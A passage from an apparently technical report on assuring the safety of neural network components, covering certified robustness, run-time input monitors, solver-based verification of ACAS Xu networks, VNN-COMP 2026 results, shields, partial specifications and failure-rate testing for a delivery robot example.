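| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |
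| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

SortNet leads at the larger CIFAR-10 radius because its design limits how fast its outputs can change as its inputs change. De Palma notes that such networks improve further with artificially generated training images, so results above 40.39 per cent are possible.

Accuracy figures are much higher when robustness does not have to be proved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. A March 2026 snapshot in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes a 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.74 per cent without attack and 66.10 per cent under attack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a deeper network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which scores higher. *VanillaBench* counts 98 models in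 this category, the newest from 2024.

These models are far larger than the seven-layer networks in the table, so certification does not explain all of the difference. De Palma compares teachers and students of the same design, which is fairer. The next table divides the CIFAR-10 test images by outcome at a radius of 8/255. The student's figures are averages over six runs, and for the teacher, the verifier tried only the first 500 images.

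| Outcome | Adversarially trained teacher | Certified student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 22% | 45% |
| Right, but AutoAttack changes the answer | 37% | 19% |
| AutoAttack fails, but no proof either | 42% | 1% |
| Proven stable and right | 0% | 35% |

The student gives more wrong answers than the teacher on unaltered images, but its behaviour under small changes is almost completely known. The teacher's behaviour remains undecided for 42 per cent of the images. A stronger attack might change some of those answers, or a better verifier might prove them stable. The teacher is the better choice when accuracy matters most, but it provides no proof for a safety case at this radius.

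The student loses less ordinary accuracy at smaller radii. It is about 7 points below the teacher at 2/255, compared with 23 points at 8/255. A proof is sometimes possible for an adversarially trained network too. On TinyImageNet, the verifier succeeded on 17.4 per cent of the images for the teacher and 32.6 per cent for the student.

A network's accuracy on unaltered images does not show how robust it is. Melis and colleagues trained one network to imitate a robust teacher using only unaltered images. Its accuracy on such images was 81.32 per cent, about 2 points higher than the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52 per cent, compared with the teacher's 42.48 per cent.

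### What a robustness proof leaves out

Liu's *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* contrasts local robustness around sampled pictures of pandas, which tools can prove, with robustness for all pictures of pandas, which is what users need. A certified accuracy of 65 per cent is a statistic about a test set. It can't be used to determine whether the network's answer on the delivery robot's next camera frame will be correct and provably robust. Running a verifier on that frame could show that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, since the frame has no label.

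To extend robustness results from test images to all images in use, developers would need to know how often each kind of input occurs. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) point out in *SMLE* that this distribution is usually inaccessible. For that reason, they set aside local robustness and work on properties that hold over whole regions of inputs, which the next section covers.

The proof also holds for only one way of measuring change. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models separately for changes of up to 8/255 in each value and for changes with a total Euclidean length of up to 0.5. A change can meet either limit and exceed the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing them all by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far above 0.5. A change of length 0.5 that falls on a single value moves it by about 127/255, far above 8/255. Someone who reads "certified robust" in a safety case should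 ask which measure and radius the developers used, and which real disturbance they correspond to. For sensor noise, measurements of the sensor could provide the answer.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Suppose one in a hundred frames from the robot's camera shows a pedestrian, and a detector always reports that there is none. Changing the pixels never changes its answer, so its certified accuracy is 99 per cent at any radius, but it misses every pedestrian. Certified accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a safety case needs separate figures for the dangerous ones.

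A proof can also focus on particular mistakes. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe *targeted robustness*, which requires only that one particular wrong answer never occurs near an input. Their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. A tool could prove that the network never labels a fast driver as slow within the radius, even if it sometimes confuses fast with medium. For the robot, the more important property would be that it never labels a pedestrian as empty pavement.

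In some tasks, a small change in the input should change the output. Liu describes a model that watches a person's movements and predicts whether the person is reaching for something or assembling a part. Two nearly identical movements can have different purposes, and a model that gives both the same label is wrong about one. Adversarial training keeps the original label on the altered example, so in these cases it trains the model on false labels.

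In an experiment Liu reports, ordinary training reached 81.55 per cent accuracy on held-out movements after 5,000 passes through the training data, while adversarial training reached only 58.52 per cent. A third method, IADA, reached 92.03 per cent. It also used a verifier to find altered examples, but a human expert checked their labels before they were used for training. On handwritten digits, where changing a few pixels does not turn one digit into another, adversarial training improved accuracy. Developers therefore need to check that the right answer stays the same throughout a radius before choosing it. The expert's checks make this possible, but they take time, and Liu names computation time as a further problem for larger networks.

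Most natural changes are too large for the radius. If the robot's camera moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white line can change from nearly white to dark grey. Rain and fog alter large parts of the picture. Even dimming a picture by 10 per cent lowers a pixel's brightness from 200 to 180, a change of 20 steps when the benchmark allows 8. A larger radius would include the dimmed picture, but also every other pattern of changes of that size, most of which no camera would produce. Training against them all would lower ordinary accuracy further.

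Specifying the change itself is better. Liu suggests proving that a model's estimate of an object's position stays within a set margin of error when the camera moves or the light changes. Dimming is simple to specify because it multiplies every pixel by the same factor *c*. If *c* lies between 0.9 and 1, the range contains only dimmed versions of the picture. A tool can then track each neuron as an expression in *c*, as it did with *a* and *b* above. For decision trees, Urban and Miné describe a method by Calzavara and colleagues that lets the engineer write the allowed change as a short program. Rain is harder to specify because it has no agreed formula. A proof would apply only to a mathematical model of rain, and the developers would need separate evidence that the model resembles real rain.

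### Detecting inputs outside the specified set

The other part of G4 is detecting inputs outside the specified set. This is the task of a *run-time monitor*, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response.

For simple measurements, the monitor can be ordinary code. If a speed sensor should report values between 0 and 6 km/h, two comparisons can detect a value outside that range, and engineers can verify this code with the tools they use for other software. The comparisons would not detect a sensor stuck at 3 km/h, so the specified set may also need to limit how values change over time.

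Nobody can write down the set of clear daylight street images in this way. A detector for images instead computes a score for how unusual an input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. One score is the classifier's lack of confidence. Another is the distance between the network's internal values for this image and those for the training images. A third is the error a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the image, assuming that a network trained to do this on the training images will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

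Such a detector's false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of unacceptable inputs it lets through. If the two kinds of input have overlapping scores, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten frames a second and the detector rejects 1 per cent of good frames. That is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, which would make the robot useless if it stopped each time. The developers could make it stop only after several alarms in a row, but then it would take longer to react to a covered lens.

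The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate because developers can collect more daylight images from the places where the robot will work. The miss rate depends on which unacceptable inputs they test. A detector that catches 99 per cent of images with mud on the lens may catch far fewer with low sun or snow, and a result from a research benchmark that mixes street scenes with unrelated pictures is weak evidence for either. A safety case should therefore give a miss rate for each fault that the hazard analysis identified, with the number of images used to measure it, but it cannot give a rate for faults that nobody thought of.

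Grese and Pasareanu describe a monitor based on a proof. An algorithm groups the training inputs into clusters, each containing a single label. A verifier then finds a distance from the centre of each cluster within which the network always gives the same answer. During operation, the monitor accepts a new input if it lies within the verified distance of one of the nearest centres. The verified regions should be larger than those around single examples because they come from groups of similar inputs.

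If this monitor accepts an input, the network is guaranteed to give it the cluster's label. That label may still be wrong, because an unusual case can lie close to familiar ones. A rejection means only that no proof covers the input. The monitor could reject nearly all camera images, because the verified distances are small compared with the differences between two ordinary frames. It is better suited to networks with a few meaningful input variables.

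Francobaldi and Lombardi distinguish methods that reject suspicious inputs from methods that "purify" them, or repair them before they reach the network. Repair keeps the system running but adds another way to fail. For example, a program that replaces a smear in a camera image with plausible pavement may erase a pedestrian behind the smear.

A detector needs its own verification because robust training of the classifier does not protect it. The detector's score is usually the output of a learned function too, so a small change to an image may push the score below the threshold. A tool can use the methods for classifiers to compute a lower bound on the score for all small changes to a muddy image and prove that the score stays above the threshold. As with classifiers, the proof covers only small changes to images that the developers already have.

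The detector and the classifier also need checking together. The property to prove is that, for every allowed change to a labelled input, either the detector rejects the altered input or the classifier labels it correctly. This is easier to satisfy than full robustness of the classifier, and it is closer to what Kurd and Kelly asked for. Testing the two components separately may overstate how well they work together, especially if the detector relies on the classifier's confidence. The same flaw can then cause both a wrong answer and high confidence in it, so the detector accepts an input that the robot has misclassified.

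A detector that rejects every input would satisfy the combined property, so the specification also has to limit how often the detector rejects acceptable inputs. The developers then have to show that both requirements hold at the same threshold.

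## Proving that outputs are never hazardous

G5 requires safe outputs whatever the input. Developers can try to prove that the network never produces a hazardous output, or they can add a component that stops such an output from taking effect. A proof is easiest for networks with a few numerical inputs, because an engineer can describe the hazardous situation as limits on those numbers.

### Turning a safety property into a satisfiability problem

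A *satisfiability problem* asks whether any values of some variables meet a list of conditions. To check a safety property, a tool lists the conditions for breaking it and asks a solver for values that meet them all. For the small network from the first section and the claim that *k* never exceeds 2.3, the list is:

0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 1

*u₁* = −0.31*a* + 0.99*b* − 0.63 and *h₁* = max(0, *u₁*)

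*u₂* = −1.25*a* − 0.64*b* + 1.88 and *h₂* = max(0, *u₂*)

*k* = max(0, 0.40*h₁* + 1.21*h₂*)

*k* > 2.3

The first line is the precondition, the next three lines describe the network, and the last negates the property the developers want. If the solver finds a solution, its values of *a* and *b* are an input that breaks the property, and engineers can run the network on that input to confirm. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds for every input in the region.

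Solvers deal with linear conditions quickly, and everything in the list is linear except the ReLUs. For each ReLU, either *u* is negative and *h* is 0, or *u* is at least 0 and *h* equals *u*. Once the solver picks one of these possibilities for every ReLU, the whole problem is linear. The ReLU in *k* makes no difference here because its sum is never negative, so there are four cases from the other two ReLUs.

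| Case | Formula for *k* | Largest *k* |
|---|---|---|
| *h₁* zero, *h₂* active | 2.27 − 1.51*a* − 0.77*b* | 2.27, at *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
| Both active | 2.02 − 1.64*a* − 0.38*b* | 1.78, at *a* = 0, *b* = 0.64 |
| *h₁* active, *h₂* zero | −0.25 − 0.12*a* + 0.40*b* | 0.02, at *a* = 0.99, *b* = 1 |
| Both zero | 0 | No allowed input leads here |

No case exceeds 2.3, so the problem is unsatisfiable and the claim is true. The range tracking in the first section gave a false alarm for the same limit. If the limit were 2.2, the solver would return *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 as a counterexample.

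Each additional ReLU can split every existing case in two, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limits of earlier solvers to this growth. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a solver of the same name that avoids much of the splitting and could verify networks about ten times larger than before.

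*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if these repairs fail. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, and says it can often ignore many of the ReLUs. In the worst case, the solver still has to check every combination of cases.

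The best recent tools use *branch and bound*, which combines splitting with the bounds from the previous section. The tool first computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. In the small network, splitting on the sign of *u₁* is enough. When *u₁* is negative, *h₁* is 0 and *k* is at most 1.21 × 1.88 = 2.27. When *u₁* is at least 0, *b* must be at least 0.64, which limits *h₂* to 1.47 and *k* to 1.93. Both limits on *k* are below 2.3, so the tool doesn't have to split *h₂*.

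An "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the equations and region the engineer supplied. It does not show that the region includes every situation that matters. The equations also usually assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds its results, which a later section covers. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 neural networks and picks one based on its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft come close in altitude. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest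 score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

Researchers use ten safety properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the drone. A tool limits the five inputs to this situation, adds the network's equations, and searches for an input where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If none exists, the property is true, but only within those limits, so it does not cover the same aircraft at 2,000 feet. To meet G5, the developers would need properties for every situation in which "clear of conflict" is hazardous, and an argument that they have not missed any.

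*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original verification times for these properties ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The group behind Reluplex later developed a successor, Marabou, and checked four of the properties on all 45 networks. The other six properties apply to one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

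VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, still includes these problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186 in 2026: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. PyRAT took less than three seconds on most of them. For small networks, it splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, which suits a network with only five inputs. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, so the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware as well as better algorithms.

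The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample isn't always a hazard. The head-on property holds for 42 networks and fails for three, but the system uses those three when its last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least a minute from coming close in altitude, so "clear of conflict" may well be correct. Another 39 counterexamples are to the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that breaks this property advises a needless turn, which is a nuisance but need not bring the aircraft closer together. Someone who knows the system has to examine each counterexample and decide whether to change the network or the property.

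### What the competition tests

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table sorts the 2026 benchmarks by what they test, based on the descriptions in that year's report. The last column gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN.

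| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 2,021 |
| Other properties | 7 | 622 | 620 |
| Both | 2 | 182 | 182 |
| Artificial problems, such as logic puzzles | 3 | 192 | 191 |
| No description | 1 | 150 | 150 |

Two thirds of the problems concern local robustness, though almost half of these come from one benchmark on classifying sentences. The seven benchmarks on other properties include ACAS Xu and one for a network that predicts power grid settings. For the grid, the tools check whether the predictions keep generators, lines and voltages close enough to their limits when demand changes.

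α,β-CROWN solved all but two of the problems on other properties and failed on 206 of the robustness problems. This does not make safety properties easier to prove than robustness. Five of the seven benchmarks have at most six inputs, while most of the image benchmarks have thousands. The proposers also chose problems that tools had some chance of solving within the time limit. The competition therefore shows that proofs for G5 are practical for small numerical networks, but provides little evidence about larger inputs.

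The reported proofs are also not all equally reliable. Most of the right answers are not known in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of image networks called vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the highest score. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the score does not confirm this, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which a search could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

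The tool SobolBox reports properties as proven after sampling the network's outputs. Its developer says these results are unsound, yet it got full marks on two of the competition's benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no such answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

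A safety case should therefore name the tool and give evidence that it is sound. The best evidence would be a proof that can be checked by a separate, simpler program. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Properties of the whole input space

The ACAS Xu properties each cover one situation. A *global property* must hold over the whole input space, and some of the most useful ones compare the network's answers to two inputs:

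- Monotonicity: raising one input never lowers the output. For the delivery robot, a larger gap to the nearest obstacle should never lead to a lower speed.
- Fairness: changing only a protected attribute, such as a loan applicant's sex, never changes the decision.
- Global robustness: two inputs within a set distance of each other never get outputs that differ by more than a set amount.

To check such a property, a tool writes the network's equations twice, with the same weights but separate variables. It then adds a condition linking the two inputs and searches for a pair that breaks the property. Suppose an engineer claims that *k* in the small network never rises when *b* rises. The tool keeps *a* the same in both copies, makes *b* larger in the second, and searches for a case where *k* is also larger in the second.

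A solver could answer with *a* = 1, where raising *b* from 0.99 to 1 raises *k* from 0.016 to 0.020. The claim is false only because of the third case in the table above, where *b* has a positive weight. This case occupies less than a ten-thousandth of the input space, so a test with a thousand random pairs would almost certainly miss it. The same claim about *a* is true, because raising *a* doesn't increase *k* in any of the cases.

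The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which can square the number of cases to check. Bounds also help less than they do for local robustness. In a small region around one photograph, many neurons stay on one side of zero and need no splitting, but over the whole input space few of them do.

Another problem with global robustness is that, unless its inputs fall into widely separated groups, no classifier that uses more than one label can give the same answer to every pair of nearby inputs, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Developers can instead require the same answer only where the network's confidence is above a threshold, or limit how fast its scores change as the input changes.

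The competition's specification format could not express a property that uses the same network twice until VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in May 2026. Two benchmarks in the competition's extended track, which covers problems that fewer teams voted for, use the new version with ACAS Xu. Neither has a description yet, but their names suggest that one tests monotonicity and the other compares pairs of similar networks. In the monotonicity benchmark, several tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so the results don't show how hard a proof would be. In the other, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and refuted four. If both networks in a pair are of the usual size, each proof covers about 600 ReLUs.

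The regular track includes a benchmark with some monotonicity checks on networks for databases and video streaming. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this benchmark, whose networks have up to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs. None of the benchmarks with a description tests fairness or global robustness, so the competition doesn't measure how large a network tools can verify for these properties.

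### Output bounds and shields

A developer who cannot prove that a network is safe can check its outputs as the network produces them. The simplest check enforces a fixed bound. For example, a few lines of code can replace any speed above 6 km/h with 6 km/h. The developer then doesn't need to prove that the network stays within the limit, but a speed within the limit can still be hazardous.

A *shield* takes the situation into account. It compares each proposed action with the current state of the system and replaces any action that could lead to harm. Suppose the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and chooses a new speed every tenth of a second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs this many metres to stop:

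0.1*v* + *v*²/2

The shield allows a speed only if the stopping distance is no longer than the gap to the nearest obstacle. With a gap of one metre, the limit is 1.32 metres per second, or 4.7 km/h. If the network outputs 6 km/h, the shield sends 4.7 km/h to the motors instead. The robot can always stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, whatever speed the network outputs.

A shield must also ensure that a safe action will still be available at the next step. The robot can always brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its shield needs a description of the states from which a safe manoeuvre exists. Developers can provide this with a *safety certificate*, a function that marks each state as safe or not.

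The certificate can be a neural network, provided somebody verifies it. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve contains such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. For every state within set limits, the tools have to prove the two properties a shield would rely on: that no state marked safe violates the safety constraint, and that the controller always moves from one state marked safe to another. The leading tools proved this for six of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other six.

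The robot's shield needs the gap, the speed, the braking strength and a prediction of what the obstacle will do. An error in any of them can make the guarantee false. If the distance sensor may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the shield has to treat a reading of one metre as 0.7 metres, which lowers the limit to 3.9 km/h. If the sensor is exact but the obstacle could be a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the limit drops to 1.8 km/h. Wet leaves that weaken the brakes would lower it further.

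The safety case needs evidence for each of these assumptions. Cautious assumptions make the guarantee easier to defend, but they may make the robot move very slowly along a busy path. Developers should report how often the shield intervenes in normal use, because frequent interventions mean that the network controls little of the robot's behavior.

### When the input is an image

For ACAS Xu, the distance to the other aircraft is one of the inputs, so an engineer can write a hazardous situation as limits on the inputs. For a pedestrian detector, the hazard is that it misses a person in front of the robot. No one knows how to write "a person is in front of the robot" as limits on pixels, so engineers can't give the solver a precondition.

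A shield has the same difficulty. It needs the distance to the pedestrian, and if this comes from the detector, the shield will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. A separate range sensor solves part of the problem, because the shield can then stop the robot for anything within a metre without recognising it. This does not work for hazards that depend on what an object means, such as a red traffic light, because a range sensor can detect the post but not the colour of the light.

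Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images. In the VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN, the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image for the controller. Verification tools treat both networks as a single network with four inputs, so the engineer can state the precondition as a position on the taxiway. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and finding one violation. The properties require the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler model of the controller, so proving them doesn't show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

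In a benchmark called cGAN, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved that the estimate stays close to the requested distance in eight of 21 problems, and found violations in 12. A violation doesn't show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

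Such proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never draws a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover fog.

The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms instead of a generator. It includes computed limits on how much each pixel can change when the camera moves slightly. For 93 of 100 problems, the best tools proved that the network still recognises the object. The movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robot's camera would shake on a paved path.

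## Showing that the model has learned the intended function

If a delivery robot's network always outputs a speed of zero, the robot never drives into anyone, so the network meets G5 but is useless. G2 requires the network to have learned the function its developers wanted, or at least the part they can claim under context note C4. To show that it has, developers need something to compare the network with, but for many tasks nobody can write down such a reference.

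Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain that a car must recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", which rules can define only in part. Developers use machine learning for such tasks because it lets them give examples instead of rules. But ISO 26262, the safety standard for software and electronics in cars, assumes that developers have a complete specification and can check each design step against it.

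Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable, giving more weight to those it recommends more strongly. If engineers can understand how the software works but have no specification, about half of each kind remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the software, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain usable but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no specification and cannot be interpreted.

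According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), training data could count as detailed requirements in supervised learning. Salay and Czarnecki disagree, because a training set is finite and may not represent the inputs the component will receive, while a specification can cover infinitely many inputs. Hawkins and colleagues understand why developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data, but they point out that this makes it hard to provide assurance for rare events such as accidents, for which they still expect concrete safety requirements.

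### Partial specifications

A *partial specification* is a condition that every correct model must meet, though some incorrect models may meet it too. Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and to add data requirements that make up for what it leaves out.

Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a classifier that answers yes or no to whether an image shows a pedestrian. It must answer yes for any standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, and no for any object 8 feet tall or more. Neither condition determines the answer for a person in a wheelchair. A mannequin in a shop window is an exception to the first condition, because it has all the right body parts but isn't a pedestrian. They suggest adding constraints from context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window.

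The height limit can expose only false alarms and the description of the limbs only missed pedestrians, so a classifier that always answers no satisfies the first condition and one that always answers yes satisfies the second. Missed pedestrians are the greater danger for the robot, and a safety case with only conditions like the height limit would contain no evidence about them.

Other partial specifications state how the answer should respond when the input changes. An *invariant* is a change *g* that should leave the answer of the model *F* as it was:

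*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every input *x*

For example, moving the whole picture one pixel to the right should not make the classifier miss a pedestrian. Local robustness is a similar condition for small changes around one input. If the output should change along with the input, Salay and Czarnecki call the condition an *equivariant*:

*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*F*(*x*)) for every input *x*

When a picture shifts one pixel to the right, a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians should shift its boxes by the same amount. Engineers can test conditions like this on unlabelled images, because the tests only compare the network's answers with each other. For the same reason, a network can pass while giving the wrong answer every time.

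A proof is harder than a test because a verification tool needs the condition stated in terms of pixels. An engineer can write "has two legs" in formal logic, but a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. They suggest describing the body as a wire frame of connected parts, which a program can match against an image. Developers still have to train part of such a model on examples, so they also need evidence that the model is correct.

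Conditions on the output are easier to check. If the detector draws a bounding box around an object and a range sensor measures the distance to it, ordinary code can calculate the object's height and reject the label "pedestrian" if the object is three metres tall.

Partial specifications can also improve the training data. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) looked for attributes that commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and used them to decide which images to add to a data set. This method works for attributes that people often mention but is less likely to find unusual cases, such as a person carrying a mattress.

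### Comparison with an exact reference

A complete specification exists when a network replaces a function that somebody has already computed. The ACAS Xu networks are compressed versions of five lookup tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, choosing one network for each table. They reported results separately for situations where the table advises "clear of conflict" and situations where it advises a turn.

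| Previous advice covered by | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Network 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Network 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Network 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Network 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. If nine in ten situations needed no turn, the first network would agree with its table 94 per cent of the time overall. The figures also don't measure how dangerous the disagreements are, because when the table advises a strong left turn, a weak left turn counts as the same error as no turn. Verification tools have nevertheless proved most of the previous section's safety properties for the ACAS Xu networks, so a network can have many proven properties and still differ greatly from its reference.

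With a finite table, developers can correct every mismatch. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. They ran the trained networks on every point in the tables and stored the right advice for each point where a network was wrong. During operation, the system first checks this store for the situation and uses the network only if it finds no entry. They call the combination of network and store a *safety net*.

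| System | Points in the tables | Network correct | Corrections stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS, which advises turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS, which advises climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 800,000 | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the tables at every point, no matter how bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger store. Christensen and colleagues trained on all the points, holding none out for testing. Overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new inputs suffers) does no harm when the examples include every input in the specification.

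Real aircraft, however, are rarely at exactly one of these points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. If the table had entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,400 feet, an aircraft 1,190 feet away would get the advice for 1,000. Christensen and colleagues note that the original table-based systems instead interpolate between neighbouring points, so their advice there can differ from this system's. For an earlier ACAS Xu safety net, verification tools proved agreement over whole regions between the points, but only with both speeds fixed and for one value of the time input.

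HCAS is also much smaller than a real system. Both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its 40 networks covers 53,792 points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion points per network.

Boniol and colleagues use *binary decision diagrams* instead of a network. A diagram finds the advice through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and saves space by storing identical branches only once. The diagrams for each 944 MB table take 1.8 to 2.8 MB and reproduce its advice exactly, while the networks for one table take about 0.5 MB but do not reproduce its advice exactly. Kurd and Kelly's context note C2 limits networks to jobs where conventional software lacks the same advantages, so under it developers would have to justify using a network here. One reason could be that the diagrams store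 only the final advice, while ACAS Xu needs the underlying scores when several other aircraft are nearby.

Agreement with a reference shows that a network has learned the intended function only if the reference is correct. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten safety properties from earlier work on the networks, and four of the properties failed for at least one table. Researchers had proved some of these properties for only a few networks, so the failures don't necessarily contradict those proofs. But a network that copied the tables perfectly would break the same properties. Someone who knows the system would have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

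A pedestrian detector has no such table. Its developers could compare it with a larger, more accurate network, but both networks might miss the same pedestrians.

### Extracting rules from the network

Kurd and Kelly preferred to examine neurons and weights instead of probing a network with inputs. For the small network from the first section, this is possible in full. The previous section divided its behaviour into cases, and those cases are an exact set of rules. One of them is:

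If *h₁* is zero and *h₂* is active, then *k* = 2.27 − 1.51*a* − 0.77*b*.

An engineer can see from this rule that, for every input it covers, *k* falls whenever *a* or *b* rises, which no amount of testing could establish.

An ACAS Xu network could need up to 2³⁰⁰ such rules. The diagrams by Boniol and colleagues suggest how complicated an exact description of the task can be, even one made from the tables instead of a network. One diagram has 483,638 nodes, and the program for all five has about 1.5 million lines. A computer can check properties of such a description, but nobody can read it all. Even so, the order of the questions in the diagrams suggested that the time until the aircraft come close in altitude has little influence on the advice, although the designers had used that time to divide the task among the networks.

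A shorter set of rules is easier to read but no longer exact. In the small network, the rule above covers 79 per cent of the input space, and applying it everywhere would never cause an error in *k* of more than 0.15. But the rule implies that *k* always falls as *b* rises, so it misses the tiny region, found in the previous section, where *k* rises and breaks the property. Before using extracted rules in a safety argument, developers need to show that the rules match the network wherever the property matters, not just that average agreement is high.

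Rules about single pixels would mean little to a reader, so researchers explain image models in other ways. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer, while others identify the training examples that influenced it. These methods can reveal *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a coincidence in its training data. If every training image with a pedestrian came from a shopping street, a pedestrian detector might be responding to shopfronts.

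Explanations are especially useful when there is no specification. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, anyone who inspects a pedestrian classifier can recognise bad logic, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. But the National Academies describe explanation methods as labour-intensive and call for more scalable ones. When each explanation covers only a single answer, an engineer could also find a hundred sensible explanations and still miss a shortcut that the next image may trigger. Kurd and Kelly wanted an analysis of the whole function, which these methods do not provide.

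### Estimating the failure rate by testing

Most developers will have to rely at least partly on statistics. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) accepts that nobody can prove a learned component safe for all possible inputs, so developers have to infer its safety from evidence about design and performance. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses performance measures and their acceptable values as parts of a specification. The robot's specification might require the detector to miss fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand.

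Suppose the detector fails in a share *p* of cases. The probability that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, developers need enough trials that a detector with failure rate *p* would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

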